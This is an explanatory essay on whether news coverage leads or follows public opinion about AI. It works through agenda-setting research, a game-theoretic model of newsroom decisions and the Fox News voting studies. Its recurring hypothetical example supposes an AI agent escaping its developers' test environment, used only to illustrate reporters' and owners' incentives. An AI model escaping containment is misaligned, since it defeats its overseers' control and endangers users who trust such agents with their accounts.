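# News Media and Public Opinion about AI: When Coverage Leads and When It Follows

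## What it means for news to lead or follow opinion

News coverage and public opinion tend to move together. When newspapers and broadcasters cover a subject more, more people name it as important, and when reports dwell on its dangers, audiences tend to worry about it more. Political scientists, economists and communication scholars have studied this connection for decades and still disagree about how much the news shapes opinion and how much it follows opinion, a question they can now also study in the case of artificial intelligence (AI).

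Americans have become more wary of AI. Pew Research Center, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), reported that 52% of adults feel more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and differently worded questions, and found more negative than positive views in every one. American news about AI is cautious too. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared English-language articles published in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024, and found that the North American ones were the most cautionary. Cautious articles may have made Americans wary, but these findings are also consistent with Americans having been wary already and the articles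 suiting their views.

The argument has spread beyond universities. In November 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed a billion-dollar network of donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on the dangers of AI, among other causes. By March 2026 he was instead blaming the heads of the AI companies, who he said were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public" (Axios, *AI CEOs are scaring America*, 2026).

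### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that the media led the public on AI can mean that coverage changed before opinion did, that coverage caused opinion to change, or that someone in the newsroom intended to change it. People switch between these claims without noticing, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

Researchers test whether coverage moved first by counting articles and survey answers over time and looking for a delay between changes in the two. In *Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting*, Stone and McCombs (1981) used data from Charlotte and Syracuse and concluded that a topic takes two to six months to become one of the public's main concerns. If the same holds for AI, a burst of coverage in January should show up in surveys between March and July, and annual polls would make coverage and opinion appear to change together. Even when coverage clearly changes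 first, it may not have caused the change in opinion.

Coverage caused a change in opinion if opinion would have been different had the news reported the same events differently, or not at all. The effect can be unintended. A reporter who covers every AI-related layoff because layoffs are news may frighten readers without meaning to. Coverage can also have an effect when the amount of coverage and the level of public worry both stay constant, if the worry would otherwise have faded.

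The claim about intent is that a reporter, editor or owner chose the coverage in order to change minds. Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia, three political scientists who built a formal model of news decisions, use "leading" only for such cases, in which news changes what the audience does and the person who decides what to report cares more about ideology than about career or profit. An owner who intends to change minds may still fail, for example by ordering a year of hostile AI stories that readers ignore.

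Sacks's charge of manufactured distrust combines all of this and blames donors instead of editors. To prove it, he would have to show that the funded messages came before the distrust, that the distrust would have been weaker without them, and that the donors wanted to cause distrust. Grant records are evidence only of what the donors wanted.

Scholars also use "lead" loosely. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of major Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14, so they infer that an academic elite, rather than a political one, is leading the debate. But byline counts don't show whether readers came to share the writers' views.

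### Agenda-setting, framing and slant

Coverage could affect opinion in several ways, and the oldest line of research concerns attention. Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important. In the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They chose only voters who had not yet settled on a candidate, since these seemed the most likely to be influenced by the news. They asked each voter "What are you most concerned about these days?" and told them to set aside what the politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they measured how much of the campaign news in the newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that reached the town dealt with each issue.

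They then compared the two lists. For the main issues, including foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights, the correlation between the weight of coverage and voters' concerns was +0.967, where +1 would be a perfect match. Most later comparisons of this kind have found correlations of +0.5 or more. One, covering the whole of the 1960s, found a correlation of +0.78 between news magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem.

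The Chapel Hill figure is striking, but it rests on a handful of issues in one town over a few weeks. It also compares the media's priorities with those of voters as a group, so it does not show that any one voter's concerns resembled those of the newspaper that voter read. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, wrote that the study had prompted a great deal of research and considerable confusion, with scholars disagreeing about which way the influence ran, among other things. McCombs and Shaw hint at the problem of causal direction in their own summary, where they write that the media may determine the important issues "in reflecting what candidates are saying during a campaign". If so, the candidates were also a source of the agenda, and voters could hear them directly.

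Agenda-setting on AI would occur if newspapers ran a month of front-page stories about AI and employment, and more people then named AI among the country's biggest problems. This could happen without anyone changing their view of whether AI is good or bad.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others. When a hospital buys software to read X-rays, one article may focus on the tumours that tired doctors miss and another on the radiologists who may lose their jobs, and both may be accurate. A reader of the first article will probably judge the purchase by its medical results, while a reader of the second will think about jobs. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field widened from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, which brought it close to the study of framing. The distinction is still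 useful because a newspaper can make AI seem more important without changing how people think about it, or do the reverse.

Slant is a systematic tilt in what an outlet selects or how it words it, compared with other outlets reporting the same events. Suppose an AI company publishes its safety test results. A newspaper that opens one story with the failures has made an ordinary choice, but if it does so every time for two years while its competitors sometimes open with the passes, it has a slant. The comparison matters because a gloomy tone may have nothing to do with the subject. Piper and Pearman found that North American articles on subjects other than AI were also more negative than those elsewhere, so much of the caution in North American AI coverage may be a general habit of the region's news.

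### Why a correlation leaves the question open

When the share of AI stories that are negative and the share of people who are worried about AI rise together, there are at least three possible explanations besides the obvious one.

News coverage follows opinion when outlets choose stories to match what their audience already believes or wants. Outlets that depend on subscriptions and advertising have good reason to learn their audience's tastes, and they learn them quickly. An editor can see within hours that a story about AI and layoffs drew twice the usual traffic, and commission another. This kind of following is especially hard to identify from dates. Editors watch their traffic daily, while pollsters may ask about AI once a year, so the coverage can appear in the data before the opinion it follows.

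Events may change both coverage and opinion. Axios lists statements by the heads of AI companies, including a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could wipe out large numbers of white-collar jobs. Reporters wrote about such remarks, but the public could also hear them in interviews and podcasts or draw similar conclusions from what was happening at work. Coverage may still have affected opinion if most people would never otherwise have heard the warning. But if every outlet would have carried it, no single editor's choice made much difference.

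Readers also choose their outlets. People who already distrust technology companies tend to prefer publications that are critical of them, so a survey will find that those publications' readers are unusually worried about AI, whether or not the coverage changed anyone's mind. In a study of American cable news, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) asked both how much slanted news changes people's votes and how strongly viewers prefer news slanted towards their own ideology.

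A recent argument about AI shows how hard it is to tell from patterns alone whether news has shaped opinion. Fortune (2026) rejected the industry's view that Americans are pessimistic because they have been misinformed. If misinformation were the cause, the article argued, pessimism would vary with media consumption, education or party, and it does not. The article instead linked pessimism to what happens to people who lose their jobs. A Norwegian receives about 67% of previous wages while looking for work and a German about 60%, while an American loses both the income and the health cover. This may well be right about the labour market, but the argument that news is not the cause is weak. If nearly all outlets carried similar warnings, heavy and light readers, Republicans and Democrats, would all have met them, and pessimism would hardly vary with news habits even if the news had caused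 all of it. The comparison between countries is also a correlation, and Norway and the United States differ in much besides unemployment benefits, including their news.

Dates can narrow things down somewhat. Wlezien and Soroka (2023), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, took American opinion on defence, welfare and health spending from 1980 to 2018. They measured coverage by counting the sentences in 17 newspapers that mentioned spending going up and subtracting those that mentioned it going down. Their method, which statisticians call a Granger test, is to predict each thing from its own past and then see whether the past of the others adds anything. For opinion in year *t* the equation is

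Opinion(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁ × Opinion(*t*−1) + *b*₂ × Policy(*t*−1) + *b*₃ × Coverage(*t*−1) + error

Here *b*₁ accounts for the persistence of opinion, *b*₂ for actual changes in spending, and *b*₃ for any additional contribution from last year's coverage. A companion equation predicts coverage using last year's opinion.

The previous year's opinion helped predict a given year's coverage. The previous year's coverage was related to opinion in the expected direction, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance (*p* = 0.12). When Wlezien and Soroka used only coverage from the second half of the previous year, its effect on opinion became somewhat clearer, but it disappeared when they added more current coverage. They conclude that news on these subjects mostly reflects public opinion, and that researchers who overlook this may overestimate media effects.

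It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Americans had argued about defence and welfare for decades, and many had a view before they read the news. AI is newer to them, and Wlezien and Soroka acknowledge that coverage may matter more in areas they did not examine. Their test also relies on timing, which can mislead. Coverage can change before opinion without causing the change, either because an outlet anticipates its audience's views or because reporters learn of an event slightly before the public does.

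### How researchers separate the explanations

Each kind of study addresses a different part of this problem. Natural experiments use events that exposed some people to a news source and not others for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The best-known case is the gradual spread of the Fox News Channel across American cable systems. To the extent that the channel's arrival in a town had nothing to do with local politics, residents' tastes cannot explain a later change in their votes. Studies of owners and readers examine whether content changes when an outlet changes hands, or how closely it matches the leanings of the people who buy it. They help show whether owners or readers determine the slant, and they are among the few studies that offer evidence about intent.

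In controlled experiments, people don't choose what they see, because the researcher assigns it at random. Most of these experiments take place in a laboratory or an online survey, where people read things they might never have picked up. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran theirs with real news outlets. They recruited 48, mostly small, had groups of them publish articles on approved subjects on randomly assigned dates, and measured the discussion that followed. Because the dates were random, neither news events nor editors' sense of the public mood could explain the timing, so the rise in discussion is good evidence that the articles caused it. A rise in discussion doesn't necessarily mean that beliefs changed.

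Records of earlier technologies, such as nuclear power, let researchers track coverage and opinion over years and see which moved first, but usually not why. Analyses of AI coverage measure what outlets printed, which researchers need to know before they can study its effects, but not what readers thought. Linkage studies match each survey respondent's answers with the content of the outlets that person uses. If researchers survey the same people again later, they can check whether a reader's opinion shifts after her outlet's coverage does, though she may have switched outlets in the meantime because her opinion was already shifting.

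Research on public attitudes to AI has mostly used the designs least able to show whether news leads or follows opinion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of these attitudes from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% were surveys, 12.4% were experiments inside surveys, and 3.2% analysed news media. Much of the best evidence on whether coverage changes minds therefore comes from elections, cable television and older technologies. Applying it to AI means assuming that people respond to news about a new technology much as they do to news about politics.

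## The Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia model of news decisions

A newspaper owner who wants to change minds about AI needs a reporter to write the story, an editor to run it, and readers to read and believe it. Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia (2002), in *When Can a News Organization Lead Public Opinion?*, built a mathematical model of these dependencies. They thought that many people who argued about media power relied on weak evidence, and they wanted to work out when a news organization can lead opinion at all. Their model is a game in the economist's sense, a description of who makes decisions, in what order, what each person knows at the time, and how much each gains from every possible outcome.

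### The players and their choices

The game concerns a single event, which either happens (*E* = 1) or does not (*E* = 0). An event can be almost anything a journalist might report. Bovitz and colleagues give the examples of a change in the crime rate, an explanation for the change, somebody's opinion of it, and a prediction of what it will lead to. The players move in this order:

1. If the event happens, the reporter either files a story about it or keeps quiet.
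2. If she files a story, the editor either publishes it (*N* = 1) or drops it (*N* = 0).
3. The audience either attends to the news (*A* = 1) or ignores it (*A* = 0), and has to decide before knowing what the news contains.
4. The audience acts, either as though the event happened (*P* = 1) or as though it did not (*P* = 0).
5. The owner looks at the outcome and either goes on investing in the organisation (*J* = 1) or stops (*J* = 0). For the editor, *J* = 1 means a promotion or a raise.

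In the basic game nobody can publish a story about an event that did not happen, so a published report is proof.

Five quantities determine what everybody does:

- *e* is the probability that the audience gives to the event before seeing any news.
- *k* is the cost of attending to the news, in money, time and effort. It is negative for people who enjoy the news enough to follow it for its own sake.
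- *q* is the weight that a reporter, editor or owner puts on career or profit, from 0 to 1. The remaining weight, 1 − *q*, goes to ideology, which here means caring about what the audience ends up doing.
- *c* is 0 for somebody who has common interests with the audience, and so gains when it acts on a true belief. It is 1 for somebody with conflicting interests, who gains when the audience is mistaken.
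- *t* is the return that the owner demands for going on investing.

The reporter, the editor and the owner each have their own *q* and *c*. Every player tries to make one of these sums as large as possible:

- Audience: −*kA* − |*P* − *E*|
- Reporter: *qN* − (1 − *q*) × |*c* − |*P* − *E*||
- Editor: *qJ* − (1 − *q*) × |*c* − |*P* − *E*||
- Owner: *qA* − (1 − *q*) × |*c* − |*P* − *E*||

The term |*P* − *E*| is 0 when the audience acts correctly and 1 when it makes a mistake, so the audience loses 1 for a mistake. It also loses *k* for following the news. The reporter gains *q* if her story appears, the editor gains *q* if the owner keeps investing, and the owner gains *q* if people follow the news. Each of them also loses 1 − *q* when the audience acts against their wishes, by making a mistake if *c* is 0 or acting correctly if *c* is 1.

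The model uses "ideology" in an unusually broad sense. An owner who badly wants the public to know about AI accidents, and is willing to lose money to tell them, counts as ideological with common interests, even if she is on neither the left nor the right.

### When a report changes what people do

Bovitz and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the owner, because everyone who moves earlier can anticipate what she will do. An audience member who ignores the news acts on her prior belief. If *e* is .5 or less, she acts as though the event did not happen and is wrong with probability *e*. If *e* is higher, she acts as though it did happen and is wrong with probability 1 − *e*. An audience member who follows a newspaper that reports every such event is never wrong, because a report proves that the event happened and silence proves that it did not. She loses only *k*, so following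 such a newspaper is worthwhile when *k* is smaller than both *e* and 1 − *e*.

But if she knows that the reporter or the editor would hold the story back, she learns nothing from its absence, and she follows the news only if she enjoys it.

The Influence Theorem lists the conditions that must all hold for a report to change what the audience does. Two of them concern the audience, which must be uncertain enough to follow the news despite the burden and must have believed something the report contradicts. For anyone who finds following the news burdensome, these two conditions require *e* to be above *k* and no higher than .5. People below that range are so sure nothing happened that they don't look, a decision that laboratory experiments leave out, and people above it already act as though the event happened.

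The reporter files the story only if she shares the audience's interests or cares mainly about her career. Suppose she would prefer readers not to know. If the story runs, she gains *q* for her career and loses 1 − *q* because readers now act correctly. If she keeps quiet, readers act as though nothing happened and her payoff is 0. She therefore files only if *q* is greater than 1 − *q*, that is, if *q* is above .5. A reporter who shares the audience's interests files at any value of *q*, since publication serves both her career and her convictions.

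The theorem's requirements for the editor depend on the owner. If the owner would make the same investment decision whether or not the story ran, the editor is independent. His career doesn't depend on the story, so only his convictions guide him, and he publishes if he has common interests with the audience. If the owner's decision depends on the story, the theorem requires the editor and the owner each to have common interests with the audience or to care mainly about career or profit. An editor who would prefer to keep readers uninformed may still publish to get a promotion.

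The Leading Theorem also requires that the last person who could have stopped an influential report be motivated mainly by ideology. That person is the editor if he is independent, and the owner otherwise. If it is the owner, he must also have common interests with the audience, and the editor must either share those interests or be ambitious enough to go along.

Many would-be leaders fail these tests. The audience may already be certain, may not care about the event, may have better things to do or may not trust the source. The owner may control the staff and respond only to sales. A liberal reporter may work for a conservative owner. Bovitz and colleagues conclude that manipulation is not inevitable. Their theorem supports the stronger claim that anyone who leads, in their sense, does so by telling people something true that they did not expect. An owner who wants people to be mistaken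 cannot lead, because an audience that knows her motives ignores her newspaper. David Sacks has charged that donors manufactured distrust of AI. That could not be leading in this sense, because it would require people to have misjudged the donors' motives or believed false reports, and the basic game excludes both.

### An example: an AI agent leaves its test environment

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escapes the closed computer system where its developers were testing it, and a newspaper learns of it. Readers are deciding whether to give such agents access to their email and bank accounts, and they would refuse if they thought agents escape. They put the probability of an escape at 30% (*e* = .3), and following the news costs them .1. The newspaper's owner demands a return of .2.

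The reporter cares mostly about her career and would rather that readers stayed relaxed about AI. The editor is also career-minded but would like readers to know the truth. The owner cares mainly that readers know. If readers are following the news, the payoffs are:

| | *q* | *c* | If the story runs | If the editor drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | .8 | 1 | .8 − .2 = .6 | 0 |
| Editor | .7 | 0 | .7 | −.3 |
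| Owner | .3 | 0 | .3 | .3 − .7 = −.4 |

The owner goes on investing if the story runs, since .3 is more than .2, and stops if it does not. The editor therefore does better by publishing, and the reporter by filing. Readers expect this, so they follow the news, which lowers their payoff by .1, instead of guessing, which would lower it by .3 on average. They would otherwise have given agents access to their accounts, but now they refuse, so the newspaper has influenced them.

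The coverage has also led public opinion. The owner could have stopped the story, because this editor cares enough about his position to obey her. If she had rewarded him for dropping the story instead, he would have got .4 for dropping it and 0 for running it. The final decision was therefore hers, and she is mainly ideological, with a weight of .7 on ideology.

Changing a single condition can make this fail. Suppose the cost of following the news rises from .1 to .4, perhaps because the newspaper now charges for access. Readers still lose only .3 on average by guessing, so they guess and nobody reads the story, even if it appears.

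If the cost is again .1 and readers think from the start that an escape is probable (*e* = .6), they follow the news, because their expected loss from guessing is .4. They find the story they expected and refuse access to their accounts, as they would have done anyway, so the report has no influence.

In the next case, the readers are the original ones, but the editor cares mainly about ideology and wants readers to stay ignorant (*q* = .3, *c* = 1). Publishing the story gives him .3 − .7 = −.4. Dropping it gives him 0, even though the owner will then stop investing. So he drops it, and readers who know what he is like stop following the newspaper.

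In the last case, the editor is the first one again and the owner cares mostly about profit, with *q* = .8. She gets .8 if the story runs and .8 − .2 = .6 if it does not. Both are above .2, so she keeps investing either way and the editor is independent. He still publishes, because he gets .7 if he does and .4 if he does not. Readers see the same story and again refuse access to their accounts. But the owner and the editor now both put career or profit ahead of ideology, so the newspaper influences its readers without leading them.

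In the model, ideology can only reduce an owner's payoff, which is at most *q*. With *t* at .2, an owner whose *q* is .1 stops investing even when readers do exactly what she wants. Yet some owners seem to pay for influence. Anderson and McLaren (2009), in *Media Mergers and Media Bias with Rational Consumers*, cite estimates that Rupert Murdoch's *New York Post* was losing $15 million to $20 million a year and that the *Washington Times*, which belonged to the Unification Church leader Sun Myung Moon, had lost $1.7 billion. The model can accommodate such owners only if *t* is very low or negative, in which case *t* no longer measures just what the market pays.

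### Reports that change nobody's behaviour

The case in which readers already expected the escape may describe a great deal of AI coverage. The story is then a non-influential report, meaning that its audience acts as it would have without it. Everyone in the newsroom can still benefit, since the reporter gets her byline and the owner gets her readers, so a business-minded owner has no reason to object.

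Readers who think an escape probable but not certain buy such a story to check. Those who are nearly certain gain little from checking, so at *e* = .95 a reader follows the news only if it costs her less than .05 or if she enjoys it. In the terms of the game, a newspaper that sells story after story about AI disasters to people who already expect them is selling something close to entertainment.

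Bovitz and colleagues judge a report's influence by comparing what readers do with what they would have done on their prior beliefs. By that measure, reporting an escape does not influence readers at *e* = .6. But if those readers trust the newspaper to report every escape, they would take its silence to mean that the agent had stayed where it was, and they would open their accounts to it. The report therefore changes what they do compared with what they would have done if the newspaper had kept quiet, which is the comparison somebody would make when asking whether the coverage had an effect.

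The game also leaves out a common reason for printing such stories: readers like to hear that they are right. The cost *k* is the same whatever the newspaper says, so readers never choose an outlet because it agrees with them. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, review models in which they do. In some of these models, readers simply enjoy agreement. In others, choosing a like-minded outlet is sensible. Somebody who leans towards refusing AI agents, and would change her mind only on strong evidence, gets more useful advice from a newspaper that applies a similar standard than from one that praises agents on slight evidence.

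If readers prefer news they agree with, profit alone can produce slant. *Political polarization and the electoral effects of media bias* (Bernhardt, Krasa and Polborn, 2008) models outlets that suppress news their partisan audience would dislike. Voters in the model understand this and allow for it, but they still lack the suppressed information, so elections can produce the wrong result. Studies of owners and readers are needed to tell whether real newspapers behave this way.

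### Several audiences and invented stories

Bovitz and colleagues also relax the assumptions of the basic game, including by allowing several audiences. The same report about the escaped agent may influence general readers at *e* = .3, confirm the expectations of software engineers at *e* = .6, and never reach people who find following the news too much trouble. An owner's interests may also match one audience's and conflict with another's. For example, an owner with shares in an AI company may want other investors to know about an escape before they put in more money, but not want the company's customers to know. So the question of whether a newspaper leads public opinion makes sense only for a particular public.

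Another version of the model lets journalists invent events. In the example, suppose that no agent has escaped but the reporter, who gains when readers are mistaken, reports that one has. She gets .8 if the story runs and readers believe it, and −.2 if she is honest, because readers then correctly carry on as normal. The editor will block the story only as long as he can tell it is false. He gets .7 for dropping it and −.3 for running it, because the owner would stop investing after a false story.

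Exaggeration is harder to catch than invention. Baron (2004) analyses it in a related model in *Persistent Media Bias*. A journalist investigates a possible hazard, such as genetically modified food or radiation from mobile phones. She writes a warning if she finds evidence of harm, but she may also write one if she finds none, because editors are more likely to publish warnings and published stories help her career. Baron's view of reporters' ambitions is much the same as that of Bovitz and colleagues.

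Baron's formulas imply that exaggeration produces more frightening stories but makes each one less convincing, at least to readers who allow for it. Suppose an AI hazard has a 30% chance of being real, and a journalist finds evidence 80% of the time when it is. If she is honest, she writes a warning 24% of the time, and readers who see one can be certain the hazard is real. If she also writes a warning in a quarter of the cases where she found nothing, warnings appear 43% of the time, and a reader who knows her habits is 59% sure after reading one. If she does so in half of those cases, warnings appear 62% of the time and the reader is only 44% sure. By the rule in the Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia game, that reader no longer acts on the warning. Baron argues that publishers may tolerate exaggeration because journalists will accept lower pay in return for the freedom to exaggerate.

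### When the audience misjudges the newsroom

The analysis so far assumes that readers know what the people in the newsroom want. If they are wrong, the newspaper can mislead them. Suppose readers start at *e* = .6, and the owner, still with *q* = .3, secretly gains when they are mistaken. If the story runs, she gets .3 − .7 = −.4 and stops investing. If it does not, she gets .3 and keeps investing. The original editor would like to publish, but he gets 0 for publishing and .4 for dropping the story, so he drops it. Readers who trust the newspaper take the lack of a story as proof that no agent escaped, and they open their accounts. They would have been right if they had ignored the news. Wrongly distrusting an honest newspaper also hurts readers, because they keep guessing when they could have learned the truth from it.

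Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023) offer one explanation for why people misjudge their sources. In their model, people learn which sources to trust by comparing reports with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is slightly biased, people can come to trust very different sources and grow overconfident in their own judgement. Seeing a mixture of sources does not necessarily help, because they judge all of them with the same biased reasoning. This suggests that someone slightly too relaxed about the risks of AI could come to distrust accurate reporters who keep covering AI accidents.

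In Anderson and McLaren's model, an owner can sway even readers who know exactly how biased she is. She cannot print falsehoods but can withhold facts, and when the newspaper leaves something out, readers cannot tell whether she is hiding it or her reporters found nothing.

In the example, readers initially put the chance that the agent escaped at 30% (*e* = .3), and the owner publishes any proof that it stayed put but hides any proof that it escaped. If her reporters always find out what happened, readers can infer from silence that the agent escaped. If the reporters find out only half the time, silence could also mean that they learned nothing, so it raises readers' estimate only to about 46%. Readers then still act as though the agent stayed put, even when the owner is hiding proof that it escaped.

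In Anderson and McLaren's model, an owner can mislead the public only if her politics are not too far from the mainstream. But she can do so even when the audience knows her motives, which undercuts the reassuring conclusion of the Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia model that this knowledge is enough to protect them. Early news about AI accidents may be especially open to this problem, because much of what a newspaper could report happens inside companies and readers have little idea how often reporters hear about it.

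### Competing outlets

Competition makes it harder for a single organisation in the original game to influence anyone, because people give up more by attending to it when they have other newspapers, programmes and pastimes. A rival can also print what the owner wanted to hide. Anderson and McLaren worry about mergers that put two newspapers under one owner because, in their model, people who buy both newspapers learn the truth.

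Gentzkow and colleagues explain why competition can eliminate slant even when both owners have the same politics. If one newspaper slants its AI coverage, the other can slant slightly less and take all its readers, while still moving their opinions most of the way it wants. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until neither slants at all. This assumes that readers want accurate news. If they want news that agrees with them, competing outlets may each serve one camp, and a single outlet trying to please everyone could be less slanted. Baron finds that exaggeration driven by journalists' ambitions can also survive competition and even get worse under it. Adding outlets is therefore a good remedy for slant that comes from an owner's agenda, but an unreliable one for slant that comes from readers or reporters.

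### What follows for a new technology

One can infer from the Influence Theorem that reports of AI harm can change what people do only while people are interested enough to look and do not already expect harm. Suppose 100 people's estimates of the probability that an AI danger is real are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each person follows the news only if the expected benefit exceeds .1. A report that the danger is real changes the behaviour of the 40 people between .1 and .5. The 40 between .5 and .9 read the report but already expected the danger, so their behaviour does not change. The 20 at the extremes do not read it.

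If AI accidents, earlier reports or bad experiences at work later move 80 people above .5, another such report could influence at most 20 others. Newspapers may print far more stories about harm by then, because many people still want to read them, but most of those stories would follow opinion. A researcher who counted articles might find that coverage of AI dangers peaked just when it was changing the fewest minds.

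By the same logic, reassuring reports would then have the most room to influence people. A trustworthy account of agents that stayed inside their test environments would contradict what most readers expected. But it would have no effect unless a reporter was willing to write it and an editor was willing to publish it, and the journalists in Baron's model, who build careers on warnings, would be reluctant.

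It is hard to say whether Americans have reached that point. The adults who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI were reporting a feeling, whereas *e* is the probability of a specific event. Someone can be sure that AI will do harm and have no idea whether a particular company's agent escaped last week. A news report can still influence what she believes about the escape, and it may affect which companies she trusts or which rules she supports. The Pew responses are better evidence that Americans have reached that point on general claims, such as that AI is dangerous, than on specific facts.

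### Limits of the model

The game ends after one event, so nobody in it has a reputation to protect. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, by Little, gives five reasons why people might sensibly listen to someone they know is trying to persuade them. The game relies on two of these, common interests and verifiable facts. Another is concern for reputation, which may help or harm the audience. In models by the economist Sobel, people whose motives are uncertain gain by being reliable for a long time, and at some point they can benefit from exploiting the trust they have built. An owner who has invested in AI could report small accidents faithfully for years and then keep quiet about a large one.

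The game also leaves no room for gradual effects, because it covers a single event and a report takes readers from uncertainty to certainty at once. Much AI news consists of forecasts, and a report that a researcher predicts catastrophe proves only that she made the prediction. Ten such reports might raise a reader's fear from 20% to 45% without changing anything she does, and this would count as no influence under the theorem. The game doesn't cover agenda-setting either, since it has no measure of how important people think an issue is. Framing fits only awkwardly, because an editor can publish a story or drop it but can't choose which considerations to emphasize.

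The definition of leading is also hard to apply because it depends on *q*, which nobody outside the newsroom can see and the owner herself may not know. In the example, the owner with a *q* of .3 and the owner with a *q* of .8 ran the same story, and the same readers changed their behaviour in the same way, yet only the first newspaper led. Even careful readers of the model can get the definition wrong. Baron's summary allows the media to lead because of reporters' and editors' career concerns, which the definition excludes. Influence is the more useful concept for finding out whether coverage made people afraid of AI, while leading matters for deciding whom to blame.

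The chain from reporter to editor to owner also describes less of the news than it did in 2002. Reuters Institute (2026), drawing on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, reported that social media and video networks had become the most common route to news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives the figures as 54% for those networks, 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. A feed's ranking software can show a clip about an escaped AI agent to someone who opened the app to see family photographs. She never decides whether to pay attention to the news, and she may not know who made the clip or what they want. It is also hard to identify the last person who could have stopped the clip from reaching her.

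According to the Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026), 27% of people get information every week from news creators, who publish mainly on these networks. A creator working alone is reporter, editor and owner at once. If she invents an AI accident, no editor can drop the story and no owner can punish her, so the audience is the only check. Audiences find creators more entertaining and easier to follow than traditional news media, which in the model lowers *k* and brings in people who would otherwise not look. But they often consider creators less trustworthy and less impartial, which should make them less willing to act on what they hear.

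People may still choose whom to believe for poor reasons. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey of Americans who regularly get news from influencers, 52% of those aged 50 and over and 35% of those under 50 said shared opinions or values were a major reason for doing so. Shared opinions are a weak guide to common interests, because a creator who worries about AI as much as her followers do may still earn more when they believe a false report of an accident.

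## Natural experiments on partisan news: the Fox News studies

People usually choose their own news, but in the late 1990s American cable companies made part of that choice for their customers. Rupert Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996, and by November 2000 about 20% of American towns had it on cable. Cable companies in many neighbouring towns had not added it, so residents there could watch it only by satellite. The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used these differences in *The Fox News Effect* to estimate how much the channel changed votes.

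### How some towns came to have the channel

In most towns one company ran the cable system, which could carry a limited number of channels, so adding Fox News often meant dropping another. Whether a town got Fox News depended heavily on when its cable company signed a contract with the channel. TCI signed early, and AT&T Broadband, which bought TCI in 1999, carried Fox News in 32.5% of the 1,955 towns it served in the study. Adelphia signed late and carried it in 7.5% of its 1,592 towns.

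The study also depended on Fox News differing politically from its rivals. DellaVigna and Kaplan relied on earlier work by Groseclose and Milyo, who compared the think tanks that news programmes cited with those that members of Congress cited. By that measure Fox News was well to the right of ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN. The study works the same way whether Fox News was conservative and the others neutral, or Fox News was neutral and the others liberal.

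DellaVigna and Kaplan matched a directory of cable systems to the election returns of 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average town with Fox News and by 7.1 points in the average town without it, the opposite of what one would expect if the channel won votes for Republicans.

But the two groups of towns differed in other ways. The cable systems that carried Fox News offered about 45 channels on average, against 25 elsewhere, and served many more people. Among towns with similar populations, those that had voted 10 points more Republican in 1996 were about 6 points more likely to have the channel. If such towns were also moving to the right for other reasons, that shift would look like an effect of Fox News in a simple comparison.

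DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns within the same congressional district or the same county, and adjusted for the size of the cable system and for residents' education, race, income and other characteristics. Within districts and counties, the 1996 vote no longer predicted which towns had Fox News. In the 3,722 towns with older records, the change in the vote between 1988 and 1992 did not predict it either. They concluded that, after these adjustments, the channel's arrival was essentially random.

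The estimated effect changed a good deal along the way. Here each town counts in proportion to its number of voters:

| Adjustments | Extra Republican gain in towns with Fox News, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.25 |
| Residents' characteristics | 0.27 |
| Residents and cable system | 0.80 |
| Residents and cable system, within districts | 0.42 |
| Residents and cable system, within counties | 0.69 |

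The last two rows show the main result, gains of 0.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7) and 0.7 points (0.4 to 1.0).

An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It gave villages and cities equal weight, included towns with doubtful data and lacked four of the states. DellaVigna and Kaplan had good reasons for changing each of these. Weighting by votes, for instance, makes the estimate describe the average voter instead of the average town. Still, some reasonable treatments of the data show no effect.

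They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there cannot be one. Towns that got Fox News between 2000 and 2003 did not swing unusually towards the Republicans in the 2000 election, good evidence that the channel was not simply spreading to places already moving right. Towns that had it by 2000 had not swung unusually between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. These last two tests are weaker because they cover fewer than half of the towns and could easily have missed an earlier trend of 0.4 points.

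### The size and spread of the effect

DellaVigna and Kaplan multiplied the midpoint of their estimates, 0.55 points, by the 34% of the population that could get Fox News on cable. This gives a national effect of 0.19 points, or about 200,000 votes. The Republican share rose by about 3.5 points in the towns they studied. The same calculation gives 10,757 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, giving him the presidency. It assumes that Floridians responded like the voters in the study, which did not include Florida.

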